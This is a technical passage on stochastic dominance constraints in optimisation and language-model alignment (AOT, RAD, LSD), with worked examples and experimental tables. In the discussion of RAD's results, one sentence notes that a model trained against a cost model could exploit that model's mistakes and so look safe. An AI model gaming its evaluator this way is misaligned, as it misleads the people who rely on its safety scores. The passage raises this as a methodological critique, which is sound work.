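Dai and colleagues first tried light-SD on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with eight assets, 22 years of returns and an equally weighted portfolio as the benchmark. The benchmark's expected return was 10.6%. The best portfolio that dominated it returned 10.65% under first-order dominance and 11.00% under second-order. light-SD found the second-order optimum. On the first-order problem, its return was within 0.19% of the optimum, but it broke the dominance constraint at 5.37% of thresholds. The solution to the second-order linear program, used as a substitute, broke the same constraint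 at 26.27% of thresholds.

The next test replayed actual daily returns since 2015 for 20 to 100 NASDAQ stocks and gave every method at most an hour. The older programs could handle no more than 512 samples in that time. For most random seeds, light-SD kept constraint violations close to zero. Where an older method earned more, it also broke the constraint much more often.

In another test, the supply at each warehouse had to dominate the demand assigned to it, which puts the decision on the dominated side. The feasible set is then generally not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply. light-SD still ended with violations at no more than 0.08% of thresholds on all three network sizes.

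### Two passing options with the same mean

Cen and colleagues object that fixing the benchmark compromises optimality, because the method can't separate two feasible options with the same expected utility even if one dominates the other. They are right when f is the mean. For example, if the benchmark pays 0 or 8 with equal chance, M and R both dominate it in the second order and both have mean 5. A solver may therefore return R, although M strictly dominates R.

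The problem disappears if the objective is f(w) = E[v(X_w)], where v is strictly increasing and strictly concave. A strictly dominating option then always has the higher f, so the pair of options in Cen and colleagues' objection can't exist. The constraint also can't rule out an option that strictly dominates the optimal choice. By transitivity, such an option would dominate the benchmark too, so it would be feasible and have a higher f than the optimal choice, which is a contradiction.

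Using v as the objective requires choosing a utility function, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary. A smaller change is to keep the mean as the objective and use v only to break ties. Any option that strictly dominated the chosen one would be feasible and have at least as high a mean, so it would tie on the mean and have a higher expected v. Any strictly increasing and strictly concave v works, so the person need not believe that it describes their preferences. With sampled data, exact ties are rare, and R's estimated mean may exceed M's by luck. Adding a small multiple of v to the mean is then more practical, and the proof still applies because the sum is strictly increasing and strictly concave.

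First-order dominance doesn't need the repair, because a strict first-order dominator always has the higher mean.

### What the benchmark decides

Choosing a benchmark is also a choice about risk. For splits between S and T, with the mean as the objective and second-order dominance as the constraint, four benchmarks give these results:

| Benchmark | Fractions in T that pass | Best mean |
|---|---|---|
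| R: 0 or 10 | ½ to 1 | 6 |
| 1, 4 or 7 | 0 to ⅔ | 5⅓ |
| S: sure 4 | 0 only | 4 |
| M: sure 5 | none | none |

With R as the benchmark, the constraint changes nothing, since T would have been chosen anyway. With S, the constraint forbids any risk. Each benchmark can be dominated separately, but no split dominates both. A person may find it easier to judge a distribution than a risk parameter, but they still need to check what their benchmark excludes.

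*Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025) deals with benchmarks that no feasible X_w dominates, such as an ideal but unattainable result in planning radiation therapy. It replaces the constraint with a penalty, α times the distance from X_w to the nearest distribution that dominates the benchmark. The distance between two distributions is the average absolute difference between their quantiles.

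For second-order dominance, this distance equals the dominance gap between X_w and the benchmark, or zero if the gap is negative. The smallest change that achieves dominance raises the worst outcomes to a common floor. For example, T has a gap of 0.5 against the benchmark that pays 1, 4 or 7. Raising T's low payment from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to its average payment and is just enough to make it dominate the benchmark.

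If the benchmark can be met, a large enough α gives the same solution as the constraint. In the worked case, α must exceed 4/3, as must light-SD's weight. If the benchmark is M, no split can bring the penalty to zero. An α above 4/3 then puts one seventh of the stake in T, the split with the smallest gap, and an α below 4/3 puts all of it there. Somebody therefore has to choose α, which is another judgement about risk. Dentcheva and Yi also point out that some problems, particularly those with decisions at several stages, have no natural benchmark.

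Requiring dominance only at a higher order also lets more options pass. With the benchmark that pays 1, 4 or 7, third-order dominance allows w up to about 0.79, which raises the best mean from 5.33 to 5.58. A higher order doesn't help with M as the benchmark, because the worst outcome of every split is below 5.

At the third order, checking only the benchmark's own outcomes is no longer enough, because the benchmark's curve is not made of straight pieces. In the example, the critical threshold is about 5.1. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025), in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*, check only the thresholds where the two curves have equal slopes, instead of every threshold, since the gap between the curves can peak only there. These thresholds depend on the candidate, so a solver has to find them again each time the candidate changes. The check must also compare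 the means, which their theorem omits. S is no worse than R at every threshold where the slopes of their third-order curves are equal, yet the curves cross at 17 because R has the higher mean.

A benchmark that the chooser already has or can afford is always feasible. In *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities*, Hu and Liu (2025) assume an investor who can afford the benchmark. The investor's utility is convex for losses and concave for gains, which can lead to reckless gambles when nothing limits the losses.

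In this setting the first-order constraint is the easier one. The investor can buy a payment for each state of the market separately, and does best by holding the least wealth in the states where payments cost most. This pairs each state with a benchmark quantile, so the constraint becomes a minimum level of wealth in each state. The optimal plan matches the benchmark in bad states and follows the usual solution in good ones.

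With a second-order constraint, the usual duality argument fails because the utility is not concave. Hu and Liu instead find where the unconstrained plan falls below the benchmark, correct it there, and use the resulting division of states to design a neural network. The network converges faster than an ordinary one in their experiments, but they don't prove that its solution is optimal.

### Improving a policy for every user

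In policy learning, existing behaviour can serve as the benchmark. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) places first-order dominance constraints on the costs of language models' outputs. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy from demonstrations without knowing the demonstrators' reward function. It aims for the policy's rewards to dominate those of the demonstrations under a range of reward functions, and its training objective uses optimal transport to pair the policy's samples with demonstrations. This is meant to preserve different styles of good behaviour, which matching only the average would not do.

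*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy and several users' rankings of its outputs. The new policy must dominate the initial one for every user, meaning that its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. The initial policy satisfies this condition, so the problem always has a feasible solution.

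The method moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second output at least as high. Suppose one user ranks four outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, A, D. Probability can move from D to any of the others, but any move among A, B and C would harm one of the users. The method takes the users in random order and, for each one, moves probability to their favourite output from the outputs that everyone ranks below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution with a score-function gradient.

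This rule is safe but misses some improvements. If the initial policy produces B or D with equal probability, a policy that produces A or C with equal probability dominates it for both users. The first user prefers A to B and C to D, and the second prefers C to B and A to D. This change isn't possible under the rule, which doesn't allow taking probability away from B.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method in Point Bot, a simulation in which a robot pushes itself across a plane to a goal. Two simulated users both preferred short paths, but one wanted to avoid certain grey regions and the other didn't care about them. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both tastes. They compared the method with two others. Self-play trained on the users' pairwise preferences between paths, and the method labelled a reward model used a weighted combination of the users' true rewards.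 The table gives changes in reward from the initial policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward. For the last two columns, they took 100 new and 100 initial paths and counted how many new paths could each be paired with a different initial path that the user liked less.

| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Equal mix of both rewards | Pairs won, user 1 | Pairs won, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
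| Reward model | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| Dominance | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only the dominance method left both users better off. However, User 1 gained 1.18 standard deviations less than under self-play, and the equal mix of rewards was also lower, so somebody who cared only about that mix would choose self-play. Requiring dominance over the benchmark rules out making either user worse off, which is a defensible rule for sharing gains despite these drawbacks.

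The 98.8% also means the trained policy narrowly missed full dominance for user 2, even on the sampled paths. The guarantee applies to the target distribution, which the trained policy only approximates. The reward-model row is weak evidence against optimising rewards, because that method gained less on the equal mix than either rival despite training on the true rewards. The experiment also has only two users in one simple environment, where a fair number of changes please both. With many users who disagree more, fewer changes would please everyone, and the initial policy might be nearly the only one the rule could reach.

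## The case for replacing dominance with a sum of quantile gaps

Exact first-order dominance constraints usually lead to non-convex problems that are hard to solve. A softer approach measures how far a candidate X is from dominating a rival Y. It adds up the quantile gaps at the levels where Y is ahead:

L(X, Y) = ∫ max(Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p), 0) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

For example, S pays 4 for sure, and R pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. R's quantile is 6 higher than S's at every level above ½, so L(S, R) = 3. S's quantile is 4 higher at every level up to ½, so L(R, S) = 2.

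L(X, Y) is zero exactly when X dominates Y in the first order. If X dominates Y, Q_Y is never above Q_X, so L(X, Y) is zero. Otherwise, Q_Y is above Q_X at some level p. Quantile functions are continuous from the left, so Q_Y is also above Q_X on a short interval just below p, and L(X, Y) is positive.

### Gains, losses and the mean

For any number a, max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0) = |a| and max(a, 0) − max(−a, 0) = a. Setting a = Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p) and integrating over p gives two identities:

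L(X, Y) + L(Y, X) = ∫ |Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p)| dp,

L(X, Y) − L(Y, X) = E[Y] − E[X].

The integral in the sum is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For S and R, the sum is 5 and the difference is 1, which is R's mean minus S's. An objective that counted gaps in both directions equally, with opposite signs, would therefore measure only the difference in means. Anything L adds to that comes from counting the gaps in one direction only.

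Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that distribution functions give the same number:

L(X, Y) = ∫ max(F_X(x) − F_Y(x), 0) dx.

Both integrals equal the area between the two curves where Y is ahead, one slicing it vertically and the other horizontally. F_S is ½ above F_R from 4 to 10, so the area is again ½ × 6 = 3.

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* that L(X, Y) is also the Wasserstein-1 distance from X to the nearest distribution that dominates Y. For S and R, that distribution is their least upper bound, which pays 4 or 10 with equal chance. Moving from S to this bound raises half of S's payments from 4 to 10, which adds 3 on average, so L(S, R) is 3.

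With the rival fixed, L gives every candidate one number, so it also ranks pairs that dominance leaves unranked. If one candidate first-order dominates another, L never gives it the worse score, but this guarantee doesn't extend to second-order dominance. Suppose the rival T pays 1 or 11 with equal chance. Then L(R, T) = 1, while the lottery M, which pays a sure 5, has L(M, T) = 3. Minimising L would choose R, although everyone who dislikes risk prefers M. L also gives a gap of 1 the same weight among the worst outcomes as among the best, which is itself a judgement about risk.

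### Sorting the samples

L has an optimal-transport form, which makes it easy to estimate:

L(X, Y) = min E[max(Y − X, 0)],

where the minimum is over all couplings of X and Y. If X dominates Y, some coupling never pays less from X than from Y, and the minimum is zero. Otherwise L measures how close the best coupling comes.

With n sampled outcomes from each distribution, the best coupling pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If the draws are 1 and 4 for X, and 2 and 5 for Y, pairing them in order gives gaps of 1 and 1, which average 1. Pairing 1 with 5 and 4 with 2 gives gaps of 4 and 0, which average 2. Nguyen (2025) gives the general argument in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*. Uncrossing two pairs keeps the sum of their differences the same and brings the differences closer together, so a convex penalty cannot rise.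 Repeated swaps lead to the sorted pairing, and sorting takes time only slightly more than proportional to n.

As long as the order of the outcomes stays fixed, raising the i-th smallest outcome of X lowers the estimate at rate 1/n if the i-th smallest outcome of Y is larger, and has no effect otherwise. In the example, raising the 1 to 1.1 lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.95. Multiplying the estimate's slope in each outcome by the rate at which that outcome changes with θ gives a pathwise gradient.

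First-order dominance is hard to train at a single threshold because it uses flat step functions. A sum of quantile gaps avoids this problem because even a small change in an outcome changes the area between the quantile curves.

Melnyk and colleagues prove that gradients computed this way become unbiased as the sample grows, if the outcomes are bounded and have densities and the penalty's slope changes gradually. The function max(·, 0) has a corner, so the theorem applies to smoothed versions of L but not to L itself.

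Samples overstate L, as they do the dominance gap, and by the same amount on average when X and Y both have R's distribution.

### AOT

Melnyk and colleagues used sorted gaps to train language models on human preferences in a method called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). The data consist of prompts with answers that people or other models chose or rejected. AOT scores an answer by the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method at the time, uses the same score and trains the model to score each chosen answer above the rejected answer to the same prompt.

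The paired version of AOT takes the log-ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's, and pushes the distribution of this log-ratio under the trained model to dominate its distribution under the reference model. The unpaired version instead pushes the distribution of scores for all chosen answers to dominate that for all rejected ones, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

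If u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest scores of chosen and rejected answers, the unpaired loss is

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−β(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎))).

Melnyk and colleagues considered several penalties. Counting the levels at which dominance fails gives no slope. Squaring the size of each failure gives a slope that fades as the failure shrinks, so many small failures may remain. The logistic penalty above keeps a slope even after the chosen score exceeds the rejected one, and it performed best in their tests.

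The main experiment trained Merlinite-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on more than 60,000 pairs of answers. AlpacaEval then used a judge model to compare Merlinite's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard deviations for the repeated runs. IPO and KTO are two other methods for training on preferences.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge, four runs |
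|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 28.8 |

AOT clearly beat DPO, but its lead over IPO was only 1 to 4 points. On other benchmarks the methods were mostly close, and KTO beat unpaired AOT on grade-school mathematics (53.9 against 51.8). Larger batches improved AOT's results, as one would expect if comparing sorted samples matters.

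Minimising the loss doesn't guarantee dominance, though. Melnyk and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes the penalty almost a straight line over a wide range. The penalty is only about 1.2 times as steep at a level where chosen answers trail by 20 as at one where they lead by 20. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making a failure at one level worse, as long as the gain at another level is slightly larger. In Melnyk and colleagues' plots for a test set, chosen scores were ahead at every percentile, but these scores are for answers in a dataset, so the plots don't show the quality of the answers that the model itself writes.

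### RAD

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues published Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which applies quantile gaps to a model's own responses. RAD builds on Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that trains one model to score helpfulness (the reward) and another to score harmfulness (the cost). Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit τ. Both methods also penalise the trained model for moving far from a reference model, its version before reinforcement learning.

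RAD replaces the limit on average cost with

L(C_θ, C_ref) ≥ κ,

where C_θ is the cost of a response from the trained model and C_ref is the cost of one from the reference model. Low costs are good, so this L adds up the levels at which the trained model does better. Call it the trained model's gain, and call L(C_ref, C_θ) its loss. A multiplier λ sets how much the gain counts relative to the reward. It rises while the gain is below κ and falls while the gain is above it.

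To calculate the gain, RAD estimates N cost quantiles for each model and solves a smoothed transport problem. A table P records how much probability moves from each of the trained model's quantiles x_i to each of the reference model's quantiles y_j. The exact problem is to find the table with the smallest average of max(y_j − x_i, 0). RAD subtracts χ times the table's entropy from this average, which favours spreading probability evenly and makes the solution change smoothly as the quantiles move. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this version by starting from exp(−max(y_j − x_i, 0)/χ) and rescaling rows and columns in turn until they all have the correct totals. As χ shrinks, the result approaches the unsmoothed L. Sorting would give the unsmoothed value directly, so the smoothing is mainly a convenience.

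Changing θ changes the probabilities of responses, so RAD uses a score-function gradient. The chain rule needs two quantities: how L changes with each quantile q of the trained model's cost, and how q changes with θ. The latter is

∂q/∂θ = −(∂F(q)/∂θ) / f(q),

where f is the density of the cost. Since f is unknown, RAD drops it. A response with cost c then earns its reward plus a bonus of

λ Σ sᵢ · 1[c ≤ qᵢ],

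where 1[c ≤ qᵢ] is 1 if c is at most the i-th quantile and 0 otherwise. Without smoothing, sᵢ is 1/N at levels where the trained model is ahead and 0 elsewhere.

Dropping the density discards the size of extreme costs, although Chittepu and colleagues motivate RAD by rare catastrophic outcomes. If the trained model is ahead at every level, a response with cost c gets a bonus of λ times the share of the model's responses that cost at least c, so the bonus depends only on the response's rank. The worst response in a batch gets the same bonus whether it costs 100 or 1,000. If RAD had kept the density, the sum would have been the highest possible cost minus c, and the update would have been the usual one for lowering average cost.

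Weights can restore some attention to the tail. The weighted gain is

L_w(C_θ, C_ref) = ∫ w(p) max(Q_ref(p) − Q_θ(p), 0) dp,

and in the update each level's term gets an extra factor w(p). With weights that rise with p, the most expensive responses count most. Subtracting the weighted loss from the weighted gain gives the reduction in the spectral risk measure with the same weights, just as the unweighted difference gives the reduction in the mean.

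### A gain does not rule out a loss

RAD's constraint puts a floor under the gain but no ceiling on the loss. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 10, and κ is 10. The table shows two trained models that meet the constraint:

| Trained model's cost | Gain | Loss | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 with chance 0.9, otherwise 100 | 27 | 9 | −8 | 100 |
| −20 with chance 0.9, otherwise 400 | 27 | 39 | 22 | 400 |

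Both are better than the reference by 30 at nine tenths of the levels, which gives the gain of 27. Neither dominates it, because the worst tenth of their responses has a cost ten or forty times as high. The version whose worst tenth has a cost of 400 is worse than the reference even on average. Since the gain already exceeds κ, the multiplier λ falls, which reduces the pressure to lower costs.

An expected-cost constraint would have rejected the version with the 400. In fact, the unweighted RAD constraint is always looser than a matching constraint on the mean. By the difference identity,

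gain = reduction in mean cost + loss,

and the loss is never negative. Any model that lowers the mean cost by κ therefore has a gain of at least κ, while a model can also reach κ by doing much better at some levels and much worse at others. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the reference model's mean cost was about 0, κ was 10 and Safe RLHF's limit τ was −10. Every model that met Safe RLHF's constraint thus also met the unweighted RAD constraint, apart from sampling error.

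Weighting only the worst tenth of costs (CVaR weights at level 0.9) would reject both models in the table, since their weighted gain is zero. But the loophole remains within the worst tenth. A model that costs −20 with chance 0.95 and 100 otherwise has a weighted gain of 15 and passes, even though its worst tenth averages 40, four times the reference's average. Anyone who wants a lower spectral risk measure could constrain that measure directly, which is the stricter requirement.

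Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the guarantee. They write that a large L "does not by itself certify" dominance in the other direction, and that the promised reduction in spectral risk holds "provided reverse violations vanish". They reply that during training the gain grows and the loss shrinks, "typically approaching zero near convergence". This is an empirical claim that the constraint does not guarantee.

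It is plausible when the same changes make all kinds of responses safer, such as when a model learns to decline harmful requests. It is less plausible when a model can lower the cost of its many ordinary responses without affecting a few very bad ones. A direct remedy would be to require L(C_ref, C_θ) ≤ ε for a small ε. Setting ε to zero gives exact dominance over the reference, and a positive ε leaves room for sampling error. The same sorted samples can be used to estimate this loss. In the table, any ε below 9 would exclude both models.

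### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions and used the result as the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. They then trained RAD with seven sets of weights, using three random seeds for each.

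The table gives the share of safe responses to BeaverTails test prompts and the results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. For HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. A win means the judge preferred the model in that row to Safe RLHF, and ties make up the rest. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | Safe share | HarmBench wins (%) | HarmBench losses (%) |
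|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.55 ± 0.00 | 11.5 ± 2.5 | 68.1 ± 2.6 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 ± 0.00 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| RAD, weight near level 0.9 | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| RAD, worst tenth | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
| RAD, linear weights | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
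| RAD, power weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |

With equal weights, the version closest to plain first-order dominance, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The improvement in safe responses, from 0.93 to at most 0.97, came from weights that emphasise the highest-cost responses. That is some evidence for giving the tail more weight, but the weights could have had a similar effect in an ordinary spectral risk constraint, which the experiment didn't include.

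Another weakness of the safe shares is that the cost model that judged them also supplied the costs in training, so a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safe. HarmBench avoids this by using new prompts and a separate judge, but the differences there are less certain. Weighting the worst tenth led to 3.7 points more wins than losses, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points. Power weights gave the clearest lead, at 9.7 points with standard deviations below 3.

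The training algorithms also differed. Safe RLHF trained an additional network, a critic, to predict future rewards and costs. RAD instead compared two responses to each prompt. A difference between the trained models could therefore come from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

Some of the added safety came with a loss of helpfulness. The reward model rated Safe RLHF's responses above those of three RAD models: the one with linear weights, the one with weight near level 0.9, and the one with weights on the worst tenth. The other four RAD models were rated about the same as Safe RLHF.

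Chittepu and colleagues also compared the full cost distributions, but they reported only the gain minus the loss. This difference was 147 ± 12 for the equal-weight version against the reference. A gain of 147 with no loss would give that figure, and so would a gain of 187 with a loss of 40. The large difference shows that average cost fell, but the trained model may still not dominate the reference.

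The worst-tenth version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, by 12.5 ± 2.8, so it can't dominate Safe RLHF. Its costs in the worst tenth were lower, by 56.6 ± 10.4 on a separate scale, so Safe RLHF can't dominate it either. The two models are therefore incomparable, even though the worst-tenth version had the highest share of safe responses. Preferring it means accepting a higher average cost in exchange for lower costs in the worst tenth.

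### Penalising the loss instead

Wu and colleagues apply L to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour what an expert values. The usual approach looks for rewards under which the expert does at least as well as the learner on average. Wu and colleagues instead learn a distribution of rewards by minimising L(expert, learner). This direction of L certifies dominance, so the expert's total reward dominates the learner's when the loss reaches zero.

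They compared this loss with matching the means on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and scaled performance so that the worst variant scored 0 and the best 1. When the learner estimated the whole distribution of total reward, the dominance loss scored 1.00 ± 0.02 and mean matching 0.22 ± 0.02. When it estimated only averages, the scores were 0.67 ± 0.31 and 0.33 ± 0.01. The expert in this test was risk-averse and the rewards were skewed, conditions in which matching means ignores much of the relevant information.

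This supports using quantile gaps to fit a model of rewards, but it doesn't show whether they work for training a policy. Wu and colleagues' original objective would have trained the policy to increase the same L, much as RAD increases its gain. They judged this intractable because the levels at which the learner is ahead are not known during training, so they trained the policy on CVaR at level 0.05 instead. They note that improving one such risk measure does not guarantee dominance.

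## The case for searching for a non-dominated model

An option that meets a fixed benchmark may still be dominated by another that also meets it. To avoid this, Cen and colleagues' method, Learning with Stochastic Dominance (LSD), searches for a model that beats the current one at every threshold in a range, makes that model the new benchmark, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. They posted the method in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The experimental figures given here come from the 2024 version.

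The search is for a non-dominated model because often no model dominates all the others. Cen and colleagues prove that a non-dominated model exists if the set of allowed parameters θ is closed and bounded and F2(η) varies continuously with θ at each threshold η. They use Zorn's lemma, a general tool for partial orders, but a shorter proof takes the θ with the lowest average F2 over the thresholds from a to b. Any model that strictly dominated this one within that range would have a lower average, so no such model exists.

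The shorter proof shows that minimising one fixed number already produces a non-dominated model, so non-dominance alone is no reason to prefer LSD's moving reference. LSD adds a comparison with the starting model, since everyone in a certain class would judge each new reference to be better than the last.

### The gap as an objective

For second-order dominance, the gap between a candidate X and a reference Y is

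Gap(X, Y) = max over η in [a, b] of [F2_X(η) − F2_Y(η)].

LSD is designed to return a model θ* for which Gap(X_θ, X_θ*) ≥ −ε for every available θ, where ε is a small tolerance. This means no rival beats the returned model by more than ε at every threshold in the range.

The gap is also a statement about utilities. Spread a total weight of 1 over the thresholds in [a, b], and let v(x) be minus the weighted average of max(η − x, 0). Then

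Gap(X, Y) = max over all such v of {E[v(Y)] − E[v(X)]}.

The maximum picks out the person who loses most, or gains least, by switching from Y to X. If the gap is −0.5, everyone with a utility of this form gains at least 0.5. (Cen and colleagues write the formula with u = −v and call u a utility function, although it falls as outcomes improve.)

Suppose the random draws don't depend on θ and each outcome is concave in θ, as a portfolio's return is. The gap is then a maximum of convex functions of θ, so it is convex, and subgradient descent can find its minimum.

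### The inner and outer loops

Starting from a reference model, LSD works as follows:

1. Set the candidate equal to the reference.
2. Draw N outcomes from each.
3. Find the threshold in [a, b] at which the candidate compares worst with the reference.
4. Move the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers its average shortfall at that threshold.
5. If the estimated gap is now −ε/2 or lower, make the candidate the new reference and go back to step 1. Otherwise go back to step 2.
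6. If the candidate still hasn't got that far after a set number of steps, stop and return the reference.

Steps 2 to 5 are the inner loop, and each change of reference is one round of the outer loop.

For step 3, LSD reuses the sorting method that Dai and colleagues developed for light-SD. It merges the two samples in increasing order, η₁, η₂ and so on, and updates each estimated curve by

F2(η_i) = F2(η_{i−1}) + (η_i − η_{i−1}) F(η_{i−1}).

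Suppose the candidate's two draws are 0 and 10 and the reference's are 4 and 4. At η = 4 the candidate's shortfall is 4 × ½ = 2 and the reference's is 0. At η = 10 the shortfalls are 5 and 6. The candidate compares worst at η = 4, so the next step is computed to raise the draw of 0, and the draw of 10 has no effect on it. Each step is thus an ordinary stochastic gradient descent step that leaves out any examples with outcomes above the worst threshold. If that threshold is above every outcome, all the examples count equally and the step is the same as one that maximises the mean.

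A policy's parameters change the probabilities of its actions, so LSD uses the score-function estimator for policies and weights each run by v applied to its total reward.

At the start of each inner loop, the candidate and the reference are the same model, so the true difference is zero at every threshold and sampling noise determines the threshold for the first step. Cen and colleagues also suggest saving time by comparing the candidate with stored samples from earlier iterations, which removes the need to keep a separate reference model. But if the models have been improving, a mixture of old samples is easier to beat than the latest model, so a candidate can beat the mixture while being worse than the latest model.

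### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem covers second-order dominance. It assumes that outcomes are concave in θ, that subgradients are bounded, and that F2 never exceeds a constant C on [a, b]. Under these assumptions, and with enough draws per step, LSD returns a model that passes the ε-test against every θ with high probability. LSD takes on the order of 1/ε² steps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about as many as subgradient descent needs for a single non-smooth convex objective.

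LSD eventually stops, even though its target moves, because it can accept only a limited number of changes. It accepts a candidate only if the estimated gap is −ε/2 or lower, and the theorem requires enough draws to keep the error within ε/4. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true F2 by at least ε/4 at every threshold in the range. F2 starts no higher than C and can't go below zero, so there are at most 4C/ε changes, or 200 when C = 5 and ε = 0.1.

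Most of these rounds are short. The inner loop finds an acceptable candidate quickly when a large improvement is available, and the improvement available in any round includes the gains of all later rounds. With n rounds left, the current round needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(n²ε²). The sum of 1/n² converges, so the total number of steps stays of order 1/ε².

The accepted changes also form a chain, so the final model has a lower F2 than the starting model throughout [a, b], unless LSD accepted no changes. This guarantee is useful if the starting model is a policy people already trust, and it doesn't require anyone to state a utility function.

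The number of draws is a weak point. Under Cen and colleagues' bound, keeping the error within ε/4 for thresholds from 0 to 10 and ε = 0.1 takes more than 41 million draws from each model, with the exact number depending on the accepted chance of failure. The bound is pessimistic. When both models have the distribution of lottery R (0 or 10 with equal chance), roughly 12,500 draws bring the average overestimate down to ε/4, but even that is far more than the batches of 128 used in the image experiments.

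The concavity assumption matters more. Neural networks don't satisfy it, and neither do policies in general, so the inner loop may fail simply because the search got stuck. Of the three kinds of problem in the experiments, only the portfolio problem has the structure the theorem requires.

### Why the interval matters so much

If the thresholds covered the whole real line, the gap between two models would never be negative, so every model would pass the test. LSD can rule out models only because it restricts the thresholds to [a, b].

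A milder form of the same problem occurs at the lower end of the interval. A rival's F2(a) can't be below zero, so if the returned model has F2(a) ≤ ε, no rival's F2(a) is lower by more than ε, and the model passes whatever its rivals are. For example, if S always yields 4, the range is from 4.05 to 10, and ε = 0.1, then S has an expected shortfall of 0.05 at the lowest threshold, so it passes even against M, which always yields 5.

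Raising a makes the test harder to pass but excludes thresholds at the worst outcomes. Suppose the range is 5 to 10 and a lottery pays −10 with probability 0.01 and 6 otherwise. Its expected shortfall is at least 0.85 lower than that of S at every threshold in the range, so LSD would accept it in place of S. But the lottery doesn't dominate S, because S never pays less than 4. Certifying full second-order dominance would require lowering a to the reference's worst outcome, where the reference's F2 is zero and no candidate can achieve a negative gap.

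The upper end can decide between two good options. Let R be the reference, with M and T (1 or 11 with equal chance) as the only alternatives. Both dominate R, and neither dominates the other. T's expected shortfall is 0.5 below R's at every threshold from 2 to 10. M's is at least 1 below R's from 2 to 8, but this advantage then shrinks to zero at 10, because M and R have the same mean. The gaps against R are:

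| Range | T | M | Lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | −0.5 | −1 | M |
| 2 to 10 | −0.5 | 0 | T |

Minimising the gap selects M if b is below 9 and T if b is above 9. If M were the only alternative, R would pass the test over the range from 2 to 10, even though M strictly dominates R. The test detects a rival only if it is better at every threshold, so a dominated model can pass by tying with its rival at a single threshold.

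### A full calculation for one family

In the family of normal distributions with mean and standard deviation both equal to θ, for θ from 1 to 2, no member dominates another in the second order.

In this family, the slope of F2(η) in θ is φ(z) − Φ(z), where z = η/θ − 1. The slope is zero at z ≈ −0.303, or η ≈ 0.697θ. Raising θ lowers the expected shortfall when η is above this threshold and increases it when η is below.

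Now hold η fixed and vary θ instead. F2(η) falls as θ rises to η/0.697 and then climbs again, so each threshold has one favourite θ. As θ goes from 1 to 2, the threshold whose favourite it is goes from about 0.697 to about 1.395. Three cases follow:

- If a is above 1.40, every threshold in the range favours a higher θ, whatever the current one. LSD moves to θ = 2.
- If b is below 0.69, every threshold favours a lower θ, and LSD moves to θ = 1.
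- If the range covers 0.69 to 1.40, it includes the threshold 0.697θ for whichever θ is the reference. That θ has the lowest expected shortfall in the whole family at this threshold, so no rival has a negative gap and LSD stays where it started.

A range that covers only part of the stretch from 0.69 to 1.40 leaves some models in place and moves others. The table assumes exact calculations, small steps and a tolerance close to zero:

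| Range of thresholds | Models that pass | End point from θ = 1 | End point from θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
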